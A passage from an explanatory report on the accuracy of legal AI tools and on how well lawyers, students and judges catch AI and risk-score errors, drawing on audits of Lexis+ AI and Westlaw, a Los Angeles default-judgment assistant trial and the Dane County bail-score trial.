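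Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that was always 90% confident and right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20. All four models were overconfident, with errors of 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate but had a larger error than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which shows that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. These models date from 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

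Legal AI tools can also give different answers to the same question. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions in two ways, once in a survey of all the states and once for three states at a time. Its answers to 12 of the questions changed, and its accuracy was 66% in the wide survey and 83% in the narrow one. Westlaw answered yes to all 24 questions both times, and seven of those answers were wrong. Asking a question twice can therefore show that a tool is inconsistent, but it won't reveal an error the tool repeats.

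People who don't know the law may ask questions that rest on a mistake. For example, someone might ask how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it contains no such requirement. Das and colleagues had a legal expert write questions with false premises like this one, and the two systems that used GPT-5 gave faulty answers to between 23% and 39% of them. Commercial tools have done better. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premise, though they tested only 22 such questions. The danger is greatest for self-represented litigants, who are the least likely to notice the mistake in their question.

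Experience with one version of a tool may not carry over to the next. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that citation errors did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 made more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The kind of error can change too. When Das and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the GDPR with the same semantic search, 36% of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 20% of GPT-4's. GPT-5 directly contradicted the evidence less often, in 5% of answers compared with 11%. A reviewer who had learned to look for contradictions would have needed to start looking for unsupported claims.

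Error rates can vary as much with the questions as with the model. The system that gave faulty answers to 8% of the original questions on the civil code gave faulty answers to 34% of the 71 questions that an outside legal expert wrote about the same code. Das and colleagues emphasise that the main trends held on the new questions, which helps someone choosing between systems. But a lawyer who had used the 8% figure to decide how much to check would have been badly misled.

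Error rates also vary by jurisdiction. Dahl and colleagues found that chatbots made fewer errors about cases from the federal appeals courts that cover California and New York than about cases from those in the middle of the country. The chatbots did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers might not expect, since they generally regard it as the most influential of these courts.

There is less evidence on document length. Williams warns that results on clean text may not carry over to a 500-page scanned record, but gives no measurements. Answer length has a more obvious effect, because a longer answer makes more statements that could be false and takes longer to check. In the 2024 audit, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

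### Errors that follow a pattern

Some errors follow patterns that a reviewer can learn. Dahl and colleagues found that chatbots were wrong most often about trial court cases and least often about Supreme Court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth and were most common for the oldest and newest decisions. A lawyer checking a general chatbot's work should therefore start with obscure, recent and local cases, which are often the ones that matter most to an ordinary litigant.

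Error rates can also differ between precedents and statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every reference to a statute or precedent in essays written by language models. Of the references to precedents, 66.9% were wrong, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. A reviewer with limited time for an essay like this should spend most of it checking the precedents.

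Commercial tools differ in the errors they make. In the fifty-state survey, Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions on the Department of Labor's list, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, and about three in ten of its yes answers were wrong. A lawyer who knew this would distrust a yes from Westlaw's tool and a no from Lexis+ AI. The causes of error also differed in the 2024 audit. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's errors, often after it had found relevant sources, while poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors. For example, when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.

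Magesh and colleagues found numerous answers in which Westlaw's tool repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case, which makes the error harder to check. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases that Westlaw's own database marks as bad law but left in the sentences that depended on them. An uncited sentence in an answer with many citations therefore deserves a closer look.

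A reviewer can use such error patterns only while they last. Magesh and colleagues saw answers change during their study, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after they finished testing. Once an audit's questions are public, a company can also correct its tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Why document review is easier to measure

The two figures for each tool in the fifty-state survey correspond to standard measures of a search. Recall is the share of relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of the items it selects that are relevant:

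recall = relevant items selected ÷ all relevant items

precision = relevant items selected ÷ all items selected

Both are well established in technology-assisted review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100,000 emails. The software selects 12,000 as relevant and discards 88,000. Lawyers read a random sample of 500 selected emails and find that 400 are relevant, so precision is about 80%, and the selected pile contains about 9,600 relevant emails. They then read 1,000 of the discarded emails and find 20 relevant ones. That is 2%, which suggests that the software missed about 1,760 in all. Recall is then

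9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 1,760) ≈ 85%

Chance in the second sample alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 78% to 90%, which the lawyers could narrow by reading more emails. After reading 1,500 of the 100,000 emails, they have a defensible figure for how much the software missed.

Williams gives two reasons why this works, besides the fixed set of documents. People can determine the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard the search has to meet is itself a rate.

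A drafted brief lacks these advantages. If it cites five cases, a lawyer can read them, find that four are appropriate, and calculate a precision of 80%. Recall would be four divided by the number of authorities the brief should have cited, but nobody has a list of those, and drafting more briefs with the same tool wouldn't produce one.

The fifty-state survey falls between the two. It covers a fixed set of states, so recall can be measured in principle, but measuring it requires knowing the law in every state. The Department's attorneys had missed 135 provisions even after months of work.

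None of these audits tested whether a lawyer relying on an answer would have caught its errors. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation attached to a false claim is potentially more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. This is plausible, but their scorers were experts looking for errors, so the audit shows only that such people can find them. If misstated holdings are harder to spot, a tool that misstates them in 5% of its answers could do more harm than one that invents cases in 17%.

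## Experiments on people reviewing AI output in legal tasks

Only an experiment on a tool's users can show how many of its errors they catch. In the simplest design, researchers choose cases whose right answers they know. They give one group of people the case materials and the AI's output, give another group only the materials, and compare the decisions. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

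Few experiments on people reviewing AI output involve legal work. The most informative so far tested an AI assistant for checking debt cases in Los Angeles (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

### How a Los Angeles court reviews default judgments

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff, issued because the defendant has not responded to the lawsuit. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. The plaintiffs in the trial's cases were companies that buy unpaid debts, and a judgment can let them take money from the defendant's wages.

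No opponent points out faults in the company's papers, so court staff have to find them. California law requires the company to state and prove, among other things, when the defendant last paid and who has owned the debt since the lender wrote it off. The company must also sue within four years of the last payment. The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements.

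The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students reviewed each case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view on each requirement became the reference answer. In 4% of the cases, the audit found a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, and in 32%, the papers contained errors that the court should have made it correct before granting judgment. If 4% of 30,000 requests have major defects, about 1,200 defendants a year lose cases that the court should have rejected.

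To estimate how many bad requests the court stops, the researchers used a random sample of 92 requests (the paper elsewhere gives 96), because judgments already granted can't show this. Six had major defects, and the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the audit covered. With only six such requests, a court that stops a third of them on average would still miss all six about 9% of the time, but one that stops half would do so less than 2% of the time. An AI assistant would therefore be added to a review that misses most major defects.

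### The trial of the assistant

The assistant works on one legal requirement at a time. It converts the filings, which average 55 pages and include scanned images, into searchable text and retrieves the pages that seem relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts quotations and tables from those pages, and software discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation linked to the quoted evidence. This check should remove nearly all invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one, and the search can miss a relevant page.

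The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with the full file, a checklist of requirements and up to 10 minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews, and the researchers do not explain why they used 408.

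On the average requirement, students were about 94% accurate with the assistant and about 88% accurate without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster with it. Both differences were much larger than chance would explain.

The published rates let us calculate how many defects each group found and how many valid items it rejected (false alarms).

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
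|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Two other requirements had no defects in the sample. Recall, the share of defects found, rose from 75% to 84% overall, mostly because of requests that did not match the complaint. For defects in the debtor's address, recall fell from 68% to 63%, but the difference is one defect out of 19 and could easily be chance.

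The assistant helped mainly by cutting false alarms nearly in half. That benefit may matter less in the real court, which rarely rejects a request and so has few false alarms to prevent. The court does miss major defects, but there is little evidence that the assistant helps people find them. Students found 8 of 11 without it and 9 of 11 with it. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help more in the court, because their unaided students were already much more willing to reject a request than court staff are. This is possible but would need to be tested on staff.

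### How many of the assistant's mistakes the students caught

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's errors. This catch rate does not cover the plaintiff's errors. On the requirements where the assistant was wrong, students who had seen its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than those who had not. This over-reliance affected few cases per requirement but appeared across requirements.

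The students caught most of the assistant's errors but did not do much better than the assistant alone, partly because they also overrode correct recommendations. The published accuracy rates imply that the assistant gave about 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, and that the students who used it made about 90 wrong decisions. If they caught 60 of the 104 errors, they missed 44, so the other 46 wrong decisions must have come from overriding correct recommendations.

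On that assumption, the students rejected only about 3% of the correct recommendations. But a reviewer of an accurate tool sees far more correct outputs than wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can cancel most of the benefit of catching errors. Students with the assistant were right about whether the request matched the complaint 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistant alone.

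*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment that measured automation bias more simply, by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. By that measure, the students in Los Angeles would look heavily biased because they accepted about 93% of the assistant's advice, even though most of that advice was correct.

The assistant saved students the most time where the law required them to find a fact in a long file, such as an address or a date. It saved 34% of the time spent on the date of last payment, which students with the assistant could check by following a link. It saved 18% on the chain of ownership, where students had to reason about several documents together, but this difference could have been due to chance. These results support the view that an AI tool saves time when its answers are easier to verify than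 to produce.

The trial can't show how much the linked quotations contributed, because students saw either both the recommendations and the quotations or neither. A third group that saw only the recommendations would have isolated the effect of adding the quotations.

### Students with ten minutes and staff with four

The students differed from court staff in several ways that could change the result. They were new to the work, while staff often have months of experience, hundreds of cases behind them and feedback from judges. They also had a checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure, and up to 10 minutes per case instead of an average of four.

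A tighter limit could make the assistant look better or worse. Unaided reviewers would probably miss more defects, which would leave more for the assistant to find. Reviewers with the assistant might stop opening the linked pages and just accept its recommendations. This second effect is plausible because Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the weight pathologists gave to AI advice. The time saving could also disappear if both groups worked until the limit.

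The students did not need all their 10 minutes. The reported times imply that they averaged a little under six minutes per case without the assistant and a little over four with it. An assisted review might therefore fit the time staff have now. But if the court allowed only two minutes per case because staff had the assistant, the trial would provide little evidence about the result.

Without AI, the students found 8 of 11 major defects, whereas the court had stopped none of six. The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer reviews, the checklist and the students' knowledge that they were in a study may all have contributed. The court might gain more from a checklist and a few extra minutes per case than from the assistant, though reviewing 30,000 requests that way would require many more staff.

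The training also made these students different from many people who use AI for legal work. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports that 71.1% of respondents to a survey in India had no formal training in the ethical use of AI, although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to a court could lead to punishment for contempt.

### Errors that people catch and errors they miss

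The Los Angeles trial had too few AI errors to show which kinds people catch. Magesh and colleagues suspected that a false claim attached to a real source is harder to spot than an invented case. The best evidence on this comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment outside law.

In one experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as that a company's emissions in a given category in 2020 were 533, and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves so that they could plant errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the statements were wrong.

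| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled value, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real value from the table, but for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A value that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

The participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the statement with the table. They had to understand the rules to catch the third, and the rules were on the screen throughout. A misquotation in a brief resembles the first kind. A misdescribed holding resembles the third, because a lawyer has to understand the decision to see that the description is wrong. The 31% appears to come from a single unusually hard table, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is.

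People who don't understand the rules also reject correct output. One statement was right, but to see why, participants needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% handled it correctly. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not help with a statement like this.

Participants did not slow down for the planted errors, spending an average of 54 seconds on wrong statements and 55 seconds on correct ones. Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors they would have made without the suggestions.

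Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the right value whenever they marked a statement wrong. These participants rejected fewer statements, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. They were slightly more accurate overall in the simple comparison, 68% to 66%, but the full statistical model showed no reliable difference. Rejecting AI output creates even more work for lawyers, since an associate who decides that an authority doesn't support the argument usually has to find another one or rewrite the passage.

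Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. An average participant had a one in ten chance of earning the bonus, so the offer was worth about 7.5 pence, compared with the £1.95 everyone received for the task. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a lawyer who could face sanctions would behave. Beck and colleagues point out that the task may also have been too difficult for extra effort to help.

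Early experience of the tool mattered less than the theory of complacency would suggest. Participants whose first three statements were all correct did about as well on the remaining seven as those whose first three were all wrong, though three examples may be too few to change expectations. Existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong statements and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

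Worledge and colleagues summarise two trials in which law students did tasks closer to ordinary legal practice. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4 made them much faster, with little or no change in quality. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 students work on legal complaints. Students took 30% less time when AI highlighted the original text, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

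Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where they can see the text around each marked passage and notice if something important is unmarked. To check a summary for omissions, they have to read the complaint itself, which may be why the summaries saved no time. Quality scores don't measure what share of the AI's errors people catch, because a writer using AI can miss several of its errors, avoid several of her own, and get the same grade she would have gotten without it.

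### Lay people with risk scores

Researchers have more experience with experiments on risk scores, because they can look up whether a released defendant later missed court or was rearrested. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested before trial. Some also saw a risk score that the researchers had built to resemble those in use.

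They scored each estimate with a standard formula, writing the outcome as 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not:

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

A participant who predicts a 20% chance of rearrest earns a reward of 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, if the person is not rearrested, and 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, if the person is rearrested.

| | Average reward | Share of trouble-free defendants rated too risky |
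|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score improved people's estimates, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw it earned more than they would have by copying it every time. These margins are small. In the data from which the researchers drew the profiles, 29.8% of released defendants missed court or were arrested. If the rate was similar among the defendants in the experiment, someone who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

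Participants also had little idea when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were not reliably related to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they saw, and those who were more confident in their own estimates performed worse. These findings are a problem for the common argument that judges can decide for themselves when to follow a score.

The participants departed from the score in 59% of their estimates, so frequent overrides are not unique to judges. But these participants had almost nothing to base a useful override on, because the profiles contained only the five facts that went into the score, plus the defendant's race and gender. They lacked what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U, the useful information that is available to a judge but not to the tool. The experiment is good evidence that people override badly when they have no extra information, but weak evidence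 about judges who have it.

Participants also used the score differently by race. When it was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They also went above the score in 30% of estimates for Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Green and Chen attribute this second difference to participants counting features such as prior arrests again, although the score already included them. A tool that treats two groups alike can therefore still lead to unequal decisions. Worledge and colleagues found that their assistant's accuracy hardly changed when they altered defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, but they ran that test without the students.

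Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving the machine's advice. In Green and Chen's study, by contrast, the average estimate moved 61% of the way from what people thought without the score towards the score itself.

One figure counts how often people changed an answer, while the other measures how far the average moved. The order of events may also matter. People in one study made a prediction and could then change it, whereas those in the other saw the score before giving any estimate. Anchoring on the score could therefore explain part of the difference, but a direct test would need to vary only the order.

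Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that more accurate predictions need not produce better decisions, because officials also have to weigh risk against other goals. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a study of 878 lay people with jury experience, warnings about the machine changed participants' estimates of reoffending but not their decisions on bail.

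Real cases also contain more distractions than these experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants receive only consistent and relevant facts, while a judge has to sort through police reports, victims' statements and much else. This could make judges worse at predicting than the experiments suggest, but it could also make a simple score more useful to them.

### The missing experiment on practising judges and lawyers

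The most useful experiment for courts would give practising judges or lawyers AI advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, and count how many noticed. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which lawyers used a specialised AI model to check whether datasets complied with their licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test involved only four of them and did not measure changes in accuracy.

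*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) hints at how experts respond to polished but wrong legal text. Language models wrote judgments for the test that candidates must pass to join Poland's National Board of Appeal. At first glance, the judgments looked legally valid even to the jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some judgments cited laws that didn't exist.

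The jury was marking an exam, so its members had to look at the provisions. A judge reading a clerk's draft, or a partner reading an associate's, may rely on a first impression instead. The exam can't show how often that happens, because nobody on the jury was relying on the AI's text.

Practising lawyers might do better than students or online workers because they know more law. They might also do worse because they have more work and less time, and expertise did not prevent complacency in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) treats the accuracy of lay participants as a possible benchmark for experts, but warns that lay participants do not represent experts. Courts could compare their staff with this benchmark, but they would still have to test the staff themselves.

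### Long-term use and real consequences

Experiments are the best way to establish that a tool caused a change in people's decisions, and researchers can plant errors in the tool's output to measure directly the share that people catch. But most experiments last an afternoon, and people may behave differently after months with a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. More than half of the trials were in medicine.

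Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of a tool on its first use from the change that comes with repeated use, which they call habituation:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer gets 88% of requirements right without an AI assistant and 94% on her first day with one. Six months later, she has stopped opening the linked evidence and gets 90% right. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −4, and the overall effect is +2. A trial that ended on the first day would have overstated the six-month benefit threefold. The habituation effect can also be positive if she learns where the assistant tends to fail.

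A third quantity, the skilling effect, compares someone who has used the tool and then loses it with someone who never had it. If the reviewer gets 85% right when the assistant is down, but would have got 88% right had she never used it, the skilling effect is −3 points. Measuring it would directly test Bainbridge's worry about lost skill. The Los Angeles students used the assistant for 12 cases, so their results are closest to the immediate effect.

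To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead decide at random for each case whether to show the AI's advice. Their results can mislead if the advice in one case changes how the same person approaches the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind* (2025) argues that judges' responses to a prediction may depend on the design of the experiment as well as on their own habits.

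Real consequences are harder to reproduce. The students in Los Angeles received $100 gift cards and dinner, and no defendant lost wages because of their mistakes. A reviewer who could face sanctions might check more carefully, but one with hundreds of cases waiting might check less. Researchers can't plant wrong advice in live cases to find out, because it could harm a real litigant. They have to wait for the tool to make its own errors and then establish the right answer in each case, which took three law students about 14 minutes each in the audit. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of the assistant with the Los Angeles court.

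## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges risk scores and record what the judges decide, so researchers can study practising judges with real defendants. Researchers usually know how often a judge departed from a recommendation, but not how often the recommendation was wrong.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the instrument works. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the PSA's development. The researchers who built it wanted scores that would be informative anywhere in the United States and would not require interviewing the defendant.

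Court staff look up the person's age, current charge and criminal history. The PSA converts these facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for an elevated risk of violent crime. It does not use race or gender.

A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines PSA scores with local law, policy and resources to recommend conditions of release. The PSA's scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction can have its own framework, so a defendant with the same scores could receive different recommendations in two counties. A recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a local decision about how much risk to tolerate.

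In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides at the first hearing after an arrest whether to require cash bail, which is a deposit, or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court and requires no payment. In the study, the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, and was free to ignore it.

The commissioner also had information that the PSA lacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest. The PSA gives two people with the same age, charge and record the same scores,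 even if the police account shows that one was about to leave the state.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a risk score by the area under the curve, or AUC. Take everyone who missed court and pair each of them with everyone who appeared. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the person who missed court had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

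AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Suppose two people who missed court had scores of 5 and 2, and two who appeared had scores of 3 and 1. If each person who missed court is paired with each person who appeared, the one who missed court has the higher score in three of the four pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of several reviews. The PSA's range comes from the *PSA Research Summary* (2021), published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the instrument.

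| Instruments | Range of AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| The PSA alone, across its three scales and several places | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Nine instruments used at sentencing | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine, in studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.65 means that, given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the score ranks the first as higher risk about two times in three. It is therefore informative but often wrong about individuals. The range of AUCs for sentencing instruments is much narrower in the larger studies, which suggests that some of the extreme results came from small samples.

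Accuracy also varies by place. In a Kentucky validation with more than 168,000 cases, all three PSA scales had an AUC above 0.64. Researchers at Policy Research found that the failure-to-appear score predicted poorly in 4,570 cases from Pennington County, South Dakota. So a judge who has read that the PSA is "validated" still doesn't know how well it works in her own court.

Studies that predict rearrest have a further weakness, because many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the number that do depends on how heavily the police patrol an area. So Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, since the court itself records those.

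### Why a judge's decisions are hard to mark

Researchers can't simply count a judge's mistakes, because they see outcomes only for the people the judge released. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same risk score. She releases 80, and 16 of them, or 20%, miss court. If the 20 she detained were like those she released, about four of them would have missed court, and she detained 16 people needlessly. But she may have detained those 20 because of something in the police accounts. If 12 of them would have missed court, she detained only eight needlessly. The court's records would be the same in both cases.

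Researchers can't observe what detained people would have done if released, so some assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score. Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors reduced this problem in a 2018 study of a court that assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would detain, so the lenient judges' cases give an idea of what those people would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

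Judges also have aims besides prediction. At sentencing, a judge may agree that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison because his crime was serious. Researchers who treated that sentence as a prediction would wrongly count it as an error. Kleinberg and his co-authors partly avoided this problem by studying bail decisions in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

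### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner a printout if the number was even, so nobody could steer a case into either group. The first published analyses cover 1,891 hearings from the first year of cases, one per person.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the decisions in both groups with the framework's recommendations. They could do this because staff calculated the recommendation in every case, whether or not they showed it. The percentages below follow from their published counts.

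| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed when recommended | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond given when recommended | 85% | 89% |
| Signature bonds in all | 705 | 705 |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. That figure matches the agreement rate in cases where the judge did not see the recommendation. When the judge saw it, the agreement rate was 75.5%.

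The judge would have made the recommended decision in about 70% of cases without the printout. Providing it raised the rate of agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. An office that measured the printout's influence only by how often the judge agreed with it would have greatly overestimated that influence.

The printout did not change the total number of signature bonds, because it moved decisions in both directions. The judge imposed cash bail more often when the framework recommended it, and less often when the framework recommended a signature bond. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Of the 232 cases in which the judge saw the printout and overrode the recommendation, 162 involved giving a signature bond instead of the recommended cash bail.

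#### Whether the printout reduced errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show only the first kind.

Random assignment gets around this because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people received signature bonds in the printout group, fewer of them had to post cash bail. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the printout changed each kind of error, even though they can't count all the errors in either group.

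Imai and colleagues reported similar counts for the two groups. Without the printout, 211 people received a signature bond and were later arrested for a new crime, while 494 received one and were not arrested for a new crime. With the printout, the figures were 202 and 503. Chance can easily produce differences this small between groups of about 945. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

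The printout did not make the judge reliably better at overriding wrong recommendations, either in cases where the framework recommended cash bail or in cases where it did not. The judge took some notice of the advice but apparently did not become better at telling when it was right.

#### What would have happened without a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the county had followed every recommendation automatically, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with or without the printout. On this evidence, leaving the decision to a judge protected some defendants from a tool whose recommendations were too severe.

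The comparison depends heavily on how one weighs the two errors. For violent crime, the evidence favours the judge if one needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone on a signature bond. If the crime is more than about three times as bad as the needless bail, the evidence does not clearly favour either the judge or the framework. Only about 5% of cases involved a new violent crime, while the framework recommended cash bail in 36%. If violent crime is the only outcome that counts, most of those recommendations must be wrong, however well the framework ranks people.

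The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide each case from the PSA's inputs. It too imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. But it had no access to the police accounts or the lawyers' arguments, and much stronger models exist now, so the result is weak evidence of what current AI could do with a full file.

#### The final results and their limits

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all 30 months of cases. Its published summary reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

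These shifts did not reduce crime. The share of people with new criminal activity was 28% with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been too inaccurate in Dane County, where people with high and low failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so even perfect decisions could hardly have changed the crime rate. An unchanged crime rate is therefore weak evidence about how well the commissioners used the scores.

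Greiner and colleagues found that the printout had one strong effect even in the first year: the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with the printout than among those without it. Consistency has some value in itself, since similar defendants should get similar treatment, but it is no improvement if the shared standard is wrong.

The study's design may have understated the printout's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that the judge saw the score in only half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing from half the files, but start to depend on it if it came with every file. The same paper notes that Imai and colleagues analysed data from only one judge. Data from one judge can't show how much judges differ from one another, however many cases it covers.

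### Virginia, Kentucky and fading influence

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. The score identified people who could receive a sentence other than prison, but judges could still send them to prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence on sentences decreased over time.

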